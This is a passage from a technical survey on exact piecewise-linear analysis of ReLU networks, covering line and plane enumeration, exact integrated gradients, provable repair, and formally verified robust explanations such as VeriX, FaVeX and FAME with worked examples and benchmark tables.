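Computing each new point takes one division, whereas full-dimensional enumeration requires solving linear programs. The table shows the list for the small network with c = 2.5 on the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0.5). In the last column, the network also includes Hinz and van de Geer's third neuron.

| t | Input | z₁ | z₂ | Score s | Third neuron's pre-activation |
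|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 0.4 | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0 | −0.4 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 2/3 | (1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 1.83 | −1/3 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first layer adds the two middle rows. If the network includes the third neuron, the second layer adds a point at t = 3/4, a quarter of the way between the last two rows. The score is affine between neighbouring points, so its lowest value is at one of the listed points. Here that value is 0.5, which proves the whole line belongs to class A.

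A layer with d neurons splits each piece of the line into at most d + 1 pieces. After l hidden layers, the line has at most (d + 1)ˡ pieces, which is polynomial in d if the number of layers is fixed. Very deep networks can still produce too many pieces, as the repeated function t(x) from the hardness results shows.

Typical networks have far fewer pieces. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) prove in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* that, for networks with one input and random weights, the expected number of breaks approaches the number of hidden neurons as the layers become wider. This need not hold for trained networks, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. On the largest image networks it took over an hour, mainly because of max-pooling layers, and storing the points could require hundreds of gigabytes.

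"Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks" uses ExactLine to map the advice an ACAS Xu network gives an aircraft as another aircraft's position changes. On one line, where only the distance to an approaching aircraft varies, the network advises "strong left" for a stretch inside a longer stretch of "weak left". Evenly spaced test points had missed the "strong left" stretch. A grid of such lines also showed an area behind the advised aircraft where the network advises a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left.

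A single counterexample on a line is enough to refute a safety property, and Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest searching lines for counterexamples before starting a slower complete verifier. But a proof for a line covers only the inputs on that line. In the small network with c = 1.5, the score never falls below 0.5 on the line from (0, −1) to (0, 1), yet (1, 0) belongs to class B. Checking more lines narrows the gaps between them but still leaves some inputs unchecked.

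### From lines to planes

*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends the algorithm to planes. The tool stores each piece of the plane as a polygon, listing its corners in order around the edge. An affine layer moves the corners. At a ReLU layer, the tool looks for a neuron whose pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others. It finds the two points on the polygon's edge where that pre-activation is zero and cuts the polygon in two along the line between them. It repeats this until no neuron's pre-activation changes sign inside any polygon.

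The small network has only two inputs, so a plane covers its whole input space. The tool would start with the four corners of the square and cut along the two diagonals, which adds the origin as a fifth vertex. The score is 0.5 at two of these points and 2.5 at the other three, so the minimum is 0.5. This matches the minimum from the first table of regions, but finding it requires no linear programs.

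Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the worst-case running time as exponential. The exponential growth can only come from depth, since the number of pieces a single layer of n ReLUs can create in a plane grows only as n².

One experiment compared SyReNN with DeepPoly on eight planes through the input space of an ACAS Xu network. Within each plane, the other aircraft's position varies, while its heading and both aircraft's speeds are fixed. SyReNN divided each plane into between 30,769 and 38,965 polygons in 10 to 13 seconds. DeepPoly couldn't determine the network's advice anywhere when it bounded the whole plane at once. With a grid of 625 boxes, it took 8 to 10 seconds and left most of the interesting area undecided. With 10,000 boxes, it took 128 to 153 seconds and still gave imprecise boundaries. The grids were uniform, so a verifier that split only the undecided boxes would probably have done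 better.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried higher dimensions. The order of a polygon's corners determines its edges, but a program that cuts solids also has to track their faces and how they meet, which took too much computation. Storing the corners also becomes impractical, because a box in 20 dimensions has over a million of them.

Like Reluplex, ExactLine and SyReNN calculate with floating-point numbers, but a second pass with higher precision can check their results.

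### Pictures of regions and decision boundaries

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) uses planes to draw exact pictures of a network's regions. It cuts a polygon along the lines of all of a layer's neurons together, rather than one line at a time. The program calculates where these lines cross each other and the polygon's edges, sorts the crossings along each line, and connects neighbouring crossings into a graph. The smallest closed loops in this graph are the new regions. A GPU can do most of this work in parallel, but not the search for loops.

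After the last hidden layer, the program goes through each region and draws the line where two classes have equal scores. Together these segments form the exact decision boundary within the plane.

For a network with 8,002 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For the much larger VGG16, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. The regions had four edges on average, which is the limit that Gaines and Bi's formula gives for two dimensions.

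Humayun and colleagues also compared a fully connected network with a convolutional one on the same plane. For handwritten digits, the fully connected network had 318 regions and the convolutional one had 8,814, even though the convolutional network had fewer parameters. They attribute the difference to convolutional layers applying the same weights at many positions in the image.

The pictures can also reveal faults. Three images determine a plane, and every point on it is a weighted combination of them. On a plane through images of 2s and 3s, some points on the boundary looked clearly like a 3, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place. The picture depends on which images are chosen.

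SyReNN computed exact regions on planes two years before SplineCam, although Humayun and colleagues call SplineCam the first fast exact method for such planes. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes extending SplineCam to more dimensions as future work.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an attribution method, meaning that it divides a change in the output among the input features. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the actual input x. Feature i receives the attribution

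IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path).

The attributions of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The average is an integral, which programs usually estimate from sample points. Estimation is unnecessary for a ReLU network because the gradient is constant on each piece of the path. ExactLine finds the pieces, and the integral is then the sum, over all pieces, of the gradient times the change in the feature. This sum is exact for a network's scores, but not for softmax probabilities, whose gradient varies within a piece. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, also uses a path sum over affine pieces.

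For the small network, take (−1, 0) as the baseline and (1, 0.5) as the input. The score falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

| Piece | Region | Gradient | Change in x₁ and x₂ | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t from 0 to 0.4 | Left | (0, 0) | 4/5, 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| t from 0.4 to 2/3 | Top | (−1, −1) | 8/15, 2/15 | −8/15 | −2/15 |
| t from 2/3 to 1 | Right | (−2, 0) | 2/3, 1/6 | −4/3 | 0 |
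| Total | | | 2, 1/2 | −28/15 | −2/15 |

A two-sample estimate of the same integral uses the gradients at the midpoints of the two halves of the path, t = 0.25 and t = 0.75. These points lie in the left-hand and right-hand regions, so both miss the top one. The average of the two gradients is (−1, 0), which gives attributions of −2 and 0, so the estimate omits the second feature's share.

The usual check doesn't catch this error. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, recommends taking enough samples for the attributions to add up to the change in output, and −2 + 0 equals that change exactly.

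Sotoudeh and Thakur measured such errors on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with a black image as the baseline. The standard method divides the path into equal steps and uses the gradient at the start of each. The trapezoidal rule uses the average of the gradients at both ends of each step.

| Network | Error with the recommended number of samples | Gradients for the exact result | Samples for 5% error, standard method | Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
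|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

(The last two columns leave out a few images that needed more than 1,000 samples.)

Sampling can be accurate, but the recommended check often passes with too few samples. Computing the exact result requires many more gradients, so it is most useful for determining how many samples a network needs, using test images. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the official implementation of integrated gradients switched to the trapezoidal rule because of these findings.

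Exact calculation doesn't settle which baseline or path to use. All of these attributions for the input (1, 0.5) are exact:

| Baseline | Path | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | straight | −28/15 | −2/15 |
| (−1, 0) | one feature at a time, in either order | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | straight | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | straight | −4/3 | +1/3 |

With the last baseline, the second feature appears to raise the score because x₂ falls from 1 to 0.5 along the path. Each row compares the input with a different baseline, and a person has to decide which comparison is relevant. A black image is a natural baseline for some photos but a poor one if black pixels carry meaning, as in an X-ray. Considering other attribution methods widens the choice further, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives formulas for a family of them from a network's affine pieces.

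### Between an image and its adversarial version

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed such examples to networks being too linear: if a network is nearly affine around an image, many tiny pixel changes in the direction of the gradient add up to a large change in the output. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

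Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this by running ExactLine on the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, whereas it would be a single piece if the network were affine there. It also crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random pieces was 1.36 for handwritten digits and 1.78 for CIFAR-10.

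Neighbouring pieces may have almost the same gradient, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. They found an average difference of more than 250% and conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

This refutes the idea that an image and its adversarial version share one affine map, but a weaker version of the explanation could still be true. For the attack to work, the slope only has to stay steep in the direction of the attack, and the gradient can change greatly in other directions without affecting that slope.

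Robust training also changed the number of pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training, had about a third as many pieces as normal ones on the lines towards FGSM images. Adversarially trained networks had about a third fewer pieces for CIFAR-10 but slightly more for handwritten digits. Sotoudeh and Thakur's summary that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear therefore fits DiffAI better than ordinary adversarial training.

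### Repairing a network on a line or plane

Once an analysis has found a fault, the next step is to correct it. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change to one layer that makes a property true on an entire line or plane. In an ordinary network this is NP-hard, because changing a weight affects the regions' affine maps and also moves their boundaries. They separate these two effects by using two copies of the weights:

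1. The first copy runs as usual, but only to determine which neurons are on.
2. The second copy computes the output. Each neuron passes on its weighted input if its counterpart in the first copy is on, and outputs 0 otherwise.
3. The repair changes one layer of the second copy. The regions stay where they are, and the output at any given input depends linearly on the change.
4. The program lists the corners of the regions on the line or plane and requires the property to hold at each of them.
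5. A linear program finds the smallest change that satisfies these requirements, or shows that no change to this layer can.

In the small network with c = 1.5, the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0.5) ends at a score of −0.5, in class B. Suppose the score should be at least 0.1 along the whole line, and the repair may change only neuron 1's weight for x₁, from 1 to 1 + δ. The requirements are:

| Piece | Score at its start | Score at its end |
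|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top | 1.5 + 0.2δ | 5/6 − δ/3 |
| Right | 5/6 − δ/3 | −0.5 − δ |

The smallest change that keeps all of these at 0.1 or more is δ = −0.6. The repaired score is no longer continuous at t = 0.4, where it jumps from 1.5 to 1.38, so the program needs a separate requirement for each side of a break.

Away from the line, the repair also brings the rest of the top and right-hand triangles into class A. But it has no effect in the bottom triangle, where (0.9, −0.95) still has a score of −0.35.

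In one experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur used a digit classifier that correctly classified 96.5% of clear images but only about 20% of foggy ones. They repaired it on 100 lines from clear to foggy images, with 16,024 corners in total. For comparison, they fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on points from the same lines, using two different settings.

| Method | Accuracy lost on clear images | Accuracy gained on other foggy images | Time |
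|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of layer 2 | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 656 s |
| Repair of layer 3 | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, first setting | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | 3.1 s |
| Fine-tuning, second setting | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | 1.6 s |

Only the repairs guarantee the right class at every point on the 100 lines. Fine-tuning with the better setting improved performance on new foggy images more than the repairs did, but its results depended heavily on the settings.

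Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired the ACAS Xu network that Reluplex had shown could give the wrong advice after "weak left". They chose ten planes that contained such errors and repaired all ten in 21 seconds by changing the last layer. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known counterexamples elsewhere and broke none of 5,466 inputs that the network had previously handled correctly. The other 290 counterexamples remained, so the property is still false for the full five-dimensional input set.

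To cover such sets, a repair has to use bounds instead of an exact list of regions. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for individual fairness, which requires a network to give the same prediction to people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as age. If only age varies, these people lie on a line, which ExactLine could check. But the paper also allows several sensitive attributes to vary, along with small differences in the other attributes, so the set is a box with many dimensions.

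Their method, ProF, first trains the hidden layers to make the bounds on their outputs as narrow as possible over each box. It then uses a mixed-integer program to find a change to the last layer that guarantees the same prediction throughout the box. On average, ProF removed 96% of the unfairness on four complete data sets, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. The guarantee covers only the boxes used for the repair. Loose bounds can force a larger change than the network needs, so Ma and colleagues use tighter, symbolic bounds in the second step to limit this.

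## Explanations that guarantee a prediction

Even an exact attribution by integrated gradients guarantees nothing about inputs off its path. A robust explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the same predicted class for every input in which the other features vary within ±ε. Some authors call such a set an abductive explanation or a sufficient reason.

For the small network with c = 1.5, the score at the input (0, 0) is 1.5, so the network predicts class A. Let ε = 1. If x₁ is fixed at 0, the score is 1.5 − |x₂|, which is at least 0.5, so {x₁} is a robust explanation. The set {x₂} is not, because with x₂ fixed at 0, the score falls to −0.5 if x₁ rises to 1.

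The set of all features is always a robust explanation, but it isn't informative, so researchers look for small sets. An explanation is minimal if dropping any one of its features would break the guarantee. It is smallest if no other robust explanation has fewer features. A classifier with three features and the score 2.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ shows the difference. At the input (0, 0, 0) with ε = 1, these are the lowest possible scores:

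| Features held fixed | Lowest score | Robust explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.5 | no |
| x₂ | −0.5 | no |
| x₃ | −0.5 | no |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.5 | yes, minimal |
| x₁ | 0.5 | yes, minimal and smallest |

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a minimal explanation is the deletion algorithm, which computer scientists had long used to find minimal sets of contradictory constraints. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied it to predictions. With a limit of ε on the changes, it works as follows:

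1. Start with every feature fixed at its current value.
2. Take the next feature in some chosen order. Ask a verifier whether the class stays the same when this feature and all the features freed so far vary within ±ε.
3. If the verifier proves it, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again for good.
4. After the last feature, return the fixed ones.

This takes one robustness query per feature. On the small network, the first query frees x₂, and the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, so x₂ stays free. The second query frees x₁ as well, and the verifier finds the counterexample (1, 0), so x₁ must stay fixed and the explanation is {x₁}.

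The result is minimal because the algorithm never fixes a feature that it has already freed. If freeing another feature allowed a counterexample early on, freeing it at the end would allow the same counterexample and break the guarantee.

The guarantee requires only a sound verifier, but minimality also requires a complete one. Suppose the verifier uses only interval bounds. With x₁ fixed at 0, both pre-activations of the small network range from −1 to 1, so the interval bounds allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 2 and the score to fall to −0.5. The verifier can't prove that freeing x₂ is safe, so the algorithm fixes x₂ again. Freeing x₁ alone can change the class, so the algorithm keeps x₁ fixed too and returns {x₁, x₂}, even though fixing x₁ is enough. Backward propagation of linear bounds avoids this because it gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, which is 1 when x₁ = 0.

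Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, measured this effect on images. On handwritten digits with ε = 5% of the pixel range, explanations averaged 181 pixels with the solver Marabou and 331 with DeepPoly's bounds. Marabou took 175 seconds per image and DeepPoly took 106. On traffic signs with ε = 0.5%, DeepPoly's explanations were nearly as small as Marabou's, averaging 385 pixels compared with 357.

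### Explanations and counterfactuals

A user can learn from a robust explanation why the network predicts this class. To see how the prediction could have been different, the user needs a contrastive set, which is a set of features that can be changed to flip the class while all others stay fixed. In the three-feature example, the minimal contrastive sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}.

Every robust explanation contains at least one feature from every contrastive set. If it contained none from some contrastive set, all the features in that set would be free to vary and could flip the class. Conversely, fixing at least one feature from every contrastive set rules out every counterexample, because the features that a counterexample changes always form a contrastive set.

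A hitting set of several sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. The minimal explanations are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets. In the example, the minimal hitting sets of {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, the two explanations in the table. The contrastive sets are also the minimal hitting sets of the explanations, as {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} are for {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this duality from a known one for contradictory constraints.

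It follows that a feature belongs to some minimal explanation if and only if it belongs to some minimal contrastive set, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a theorem. The free features, which papers in this field often call "irrelevant", are irrelevant only relative to one explanation. For example, x₂ is not in the explanation {x₁}, but it cannot be dropped from {x₂, x₃}.

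Small contrastive sets can also save queries. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) first looks for single features that can flip the class. Every explanation must contain these features, so the deletion algorithm can skip testing them. If two features can flip the class together, every explanation contains at least one of them, so there is no need to test freeing both.

### Finding the smallest set

The duality leads to an algorithm for the smallest explanation, which Ignatiev and colleagues also describe. It collects contrastive sets one at a time and always tests the smallest set of features that hits all of them. For the three-feature example, a run might look like this:

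| Set to test | Counterexample when only this set is fixed | New contrastive set |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1) | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |
| {x₂} | (1, 0, 1) | {x₁, x₃} |
| {x₃} | (1, 1, 0) | {x₁, x₂} |
| {x₁} | none exists | |

The last set is an explanation. No explanation can be smaller, because each one must share at least one element with every contrastive set found so far, and {x₁} is a smallest set that does.

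Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, although modern solvers can often find one. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this method is often more efficient than searching for a smallest explanation directly. But Wu and colleagues consider it too slow for large networks and images.

Finding a smallest explanation is harder than answering a single verification query. Deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists means asking whether there is some choice of k features such that, for all values of the others, the class stays the same. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is larger than NP, and Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding a smallest explanation is hard for this class. Even with a verifier that answered every query instantly, a program might need exponentially many queries.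 In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) trace this result for neural networks to a 2020 paper by Barceló and colleagues, and add that the task remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer. Practical tools therefore compute minimal explanations rather than smallest ones.

### VeriX and VeriX+

Ignatiev and colleagues encoded networks as mixed-integer programs and let the free features take any value. Their networks for telling two digits apart had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. VeriX limits the change in each free feature to ±ε and runs the deletion algorithm with Marabou. For networks that output a number instead of a class, it requires the output to change by at most a chosen amount.

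VeriX orders the pixels by changing one at a time and recording how much the network's confidence changes. It tries to free the least sensitive pixels first, so that it frees many before the first counterexample appears. For the digits, this order gave explanations averaging 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. The time per image was similar.

The explanations often include pixels that look empty. For a handwritten 2, VeriX keeps some black background pixels because making them white could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. In another test, a network used images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centre of the taxiway. The explanations covered the painted lines, as expected, but also the bottom middle of the image, because the network's estimate depends on whether there is a centreline there.

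Wu and colleagues compare VeriX with Anchors, a sampling method that picks image segments intended to be nearly sufficient for the prediction. Anchors took 13 seconds per digit, compared with 175 for VeriX, but its explanations averaged 495 pixels. When the rest of the image was replaced with parts of other images, only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations kept their class in all 1,000 tests. The 100% that Wu and colleagues list for VeriX applies to changes of at most 5% per pixel, which are much smaller than those in the Anchors test. The comparison therefore shows that Anchors offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show that VeriX's explanations would keep their class if the rest of the image were replaced.

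One query per pixel takes too long for larger images. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present VeriX+, which makes three main changes:

- **Binary search.** The program tries to free half of the features with a single query. If this fails, it splits the half again and continues with the smaller batches. Since the order stays the same, the explanation does too, but a batch of 50 unneeded pixels may take one query instead of 50.
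- **A better order.** For each pixel, the program lets only that pixel vary by ±ε and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tries the pixels with the highest bounds first. VeriX's own order ignores ε, because it sets pixels to zero or inverts them.
- **Likely rivals first.** Each query has to rule out every other class. The program starts with the class that has the second-highest score, because one counterexample is enough to end the query.

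The table gives averages for three convolutional networks, over those of the first 100 test images whose class could change within ε.

| Images and ε | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: time | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5% | 106 | 439 s | 101 | 42 s |
| Traffic signs, 1% | 569 | 1,898 s | 356 | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 665 | 1,617 s | 554 | 371 s |

VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older algorithm that tests both halves of a batch before splitting either. With VeriX's order, this reduced the average explanation for a fully connected traffic-sign network from 529 to 485 pixels. With the better order, it reduced the average by less than one pixel and took longer.

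### FaVeX

VeriX+ starts every query from scratch, although each query differs from the last by only a few freed features. FaVeX, a faster algorithm by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, uses a branch-and-bound verifier and saves work in three ways.

FaVeX begins with binary search and gives each batch only a tenth of the usual time limit. Once a batch has shrunk to a single feature that the verifier can't free, FaVeX switches to testing one feature at a time. Large batches of unneeded features are rare from then on, so testing for them mostly wastes time.

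Second, FaVeX reuses branches by starting each search from the cases at the ends of the last search tree. If the proof for one set of free features needed a split on neuron 1, the next query starts with one case where that neuron is on and one where it is off. This is sound even when the set of inputs grows, because the two cases still cover every input and the verifier bounds each of them again. Elsaleh and colleagues, who also tested their method on explanations, reuse learned conflicts, but these carry over only to smaller input sets, for instance when the program halves a batch that failed.

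Third, FaVeX looks for counterexamples close to the previous near miss. In the small network with c = 1.5, the search with only x₂ free ends at a point such as (0, 1), where the score is 0.5. When FaVeX frees x₁ too, it keeps x₂ at 1, varies only x₁, and finds the counterexample (1, 1), where the score is −0.5.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban ran all methods with the same verifier on small fully connected networks, using 100 images for each row:

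| ReLUs | Images | One at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | Digits | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

FaVeX is up to 13 times as fast as binary search on the networks with 20 ReLUs and up to 16 times as fast on those with 100. Most of the gain comes from searching for counterexamples near the previous point. In the fourth row, for example, reusing branches reduces the time from 477 to 275 seconds, this search reduces it to 55, and switching to single features reduces it to 30.

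### Features that the verifier can't settle

When the verifier runs out of time, as it often does on large networks, the deletion algorithm fixes the feature again, so a long explanation may consist mostly of features that nobody has shown to matter. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban propose a new definition, the verifier-optimal robust explanation, which sorts the features into three groups:

- **Invariants.** The verifier proves that the class stays the same when all of these vary together.
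- **Unknowns.** The verifier ran out of time when the program tried to free these.
- **Counterfactuals.** The verifier finds a counterexample when one of these varies together with all the invariants and unknowns.

The explanation consists of the unknown features and the counterfactuals, and fixing both still guarantees the prediction. The program now leaves unknown features free while it tests later ones, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the small network, a verifier with only interval bounds and an attack would label x₂ unknown and x₁ a counterfactual, which at least identifies x₁ as the feature that can change the class.

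The table compares the two definitions on larger convolutional networks produced by certified training. All rows use FaVeX with a limit of 60 seconds per query.

| ReLUs | Images and ε | Definition | Explanation size | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | Digits, 0.25 | standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 2,690 s |
| | | new | 255 | 160 | 94 | 613 s |
| 24,600 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 8,984 s |
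| | | new | 462 | 210 | 252 | 1,151 s |
| 230,000 | Digits, 0.25 | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 14,318 s |
| | | new | 457 | 207 | 249 | 4,447 s |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 25,487 s |
| | | new | 733 | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s |

On the largest network, using the standard definition took about seven hours per CIFAR-10 image and produced no counterfactuals, while using the new definition took under two hours and produced 467. These averages cover only three images for the larger network and ten for the smaller one, but the pattern is the same in every row.

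However, a feature labelled counterfactual under the new definition isn't necessarily one that every explanation needs, because its counterexample may also depend on changes to the unknown features. In De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban's example of a nine-input network for diagnosing breast cancer, feature 8 is an invariant under the standard definition and a counterfactual under the new one.

FaVeX's other improvements also matter less on these networks. FaVeX was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the faster of the two older search methods on digits, but only 5% to 12% faster on CIFAR-10. Branch reuse didn't help, probably because a split that was useful for one query is rarely useful for the next when there are so many neurons.

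### Freeing many features with one bound

All these methods test features in a fixed order. A program can't avoid relying on an order by testing every feature separately and freeing all those that pass. In the small network with c = 1.5, take the input (−0.4, 0). The score stays at or above 0.3 if only x₁ varies by up to 1, and at or above 0.9 if only x₂ does. But if both vary, it can fall to −0.1, as it does at (0.6, 1).

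*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear bounds from CROWN to free many features together. A linear bound on the score gives the amount each feature can lower it in the worst case, and these amounts add up. The program can free any group of features whose total is less than the margin, the bound's value at the original input.

At the input (0, 0) with c = 1.5, the linear bound for the whole box is s ≥ −0.5 − x₁. This is already negative at the input, so the program can't free anything. FAME therefore starts with a smaller set of inputs, in which at most m features differ from their original values. With m = 1, both pre-activations of the small network lie between −1 and 1, and the bound improves to s ≥ 0.5 − x₁. The margin at the input is now 0.5. Varying x₁ could lower the bound by 1, which is more than the margin, but varying x₂ doesn't change it. The program therefore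 correctly frees x₂ and keeps x₁.

After each round, FAME recomputes the bounds with the freed features varying and tries to free more. With several rival classes, each has its own margin, and choosing the largest group of features to free is an NP-hard packing problem. A greedy rule always picks the feature that uses up the smallest share of any margin. It came within about nine features of the best choice on average and was roughly ten times as fast as an exact solver.

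The resulting explanation is minimal only as far as CROWN's bounds can tell. For an exact result, VeriX+ can continue from there with Marabou.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
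| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

On three of the four networks, FAME's explanations were smaller than the minimal ones from VeriX+, even though FAME uses weaker bounds. No feature can be dropped from a minimal explanation, but a smaller one may still exist, and FAME has a better method for choosing features. FAME's explanations were larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. They also produced explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10, and believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture.

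### Guarantees against one class

A robust explanation has to rule out every other class, even though some errors are much worse than others. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit is more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* introduces ViTaX, a method that lets the user choose which class to guard against.

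ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they push the network towards the named class. It then looks for the longest list of top-ranked features that can all vary by ±ε without that class's score reaching the predicted class's score. In an example with 16 features, the full list fails this test, as do the first eight features, but the first four pass. Further tests show that the first five pass and the first six fail. The search takes about log₂(n) queries for n features, and the program answers each query using star sets.

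Here the chosen features vary while all the others stay fixed. A robust explanation does the opposite, and the two are easy to confuse. At the input (−0.4, 0) of the small network, x₁ can lower the score more than x₂, so ViTaX's method would return {x₁}, meaning that the class persists even if x₁ changes. The deletion algorithm, starting with the less sensitive x₂, would also return {x₁}, but this means that the class persists as long as x₁ does not change.

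ViTaX's basic guarantee also covers only the named class. The network provably won't misclassify the stop sign as a 60 km/h sign, but it might still misclassify it as a "no passing" sign. Checking only one class is reasonable if verification time is scarce and the user knows which errors are dangerous, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors the user didn't think of.

### Models built to be explained

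Finding a smallest explanation becomes much easier if the network has a suitable structure. A neural additive model computes

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small network with a single input. Bassan and colleagues find smallest explanations for such models in three steps:

1. For each feature, use a verifier to find out how far it can lower the score within ±ε. The numbers only need to be precise enough to rank the features, and the program can treat all features in parallel.
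2. Sort the features from the smallest drop to the largest.
3. Use binary search to find how many features, from the start of this list, the program can free together.

The earlier score 2.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ is additive. Its features can lower the score by 2, 1 and 1, so the program tries to free x₂ and x₃ first. Together they can lower the score by 2, which is within the available 2.5. Freeing x₁ as well would exceed that limit, so the explanation is {x₁}. No other choice can free more features, because the first k features in the sorted list lower the score by the least that any k features can. After sorting, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

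The small network isn't additive, because the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. At (−0.4, 0), changing each feature alone can lower the score by 1.2 and 0.6 respectively, but changing both can lower it by only 1.6.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting each fᵢ at sample points. Bassan and colleagues use a credit data set to show how this can mislead. One feature might appear to determine the class because no other feature seems able to change it at the sampled points, even though another feature's curve dips far enough between two of them to flip the class. In their experiments, the new algorithm was faster than the deletion-based methods and found smaller explanations, although it solves a harder problem. It requires a model in which features can't interact, which probably suits tables of data better than images.

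### Size, order and unlikely inputs

An explanation that covers most of an image is hard to learn from. VeriX+ explanations for CIFAR-10 averaged 554 of the 1,024 pixels, and those for the largest digit classifier in the FaVeX experiments covered more than half of the image. A better verifier can remove only the pixels that the network doesn't need. The remaining pixels depend on the network itself, which training can change. Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the average explanation for correctly classified digits from 177 to 128 pixels.

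An explanation's size can be useful even if the picture it forms isn't. In the same VeriX+ experiments, explanations for misclassified digits averaged 399 pixels. When Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier photos or traffic signs instead of digits, the explanations were usually much larger. A randomly chosen photo had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 93% of the time, and a traffic sign did 98% of the time. Explanation size separated these images from digits better than the network's confidence did. It is still unknown whether the explanations help people understand a network, and Wu and colleagues leave that question to future work.

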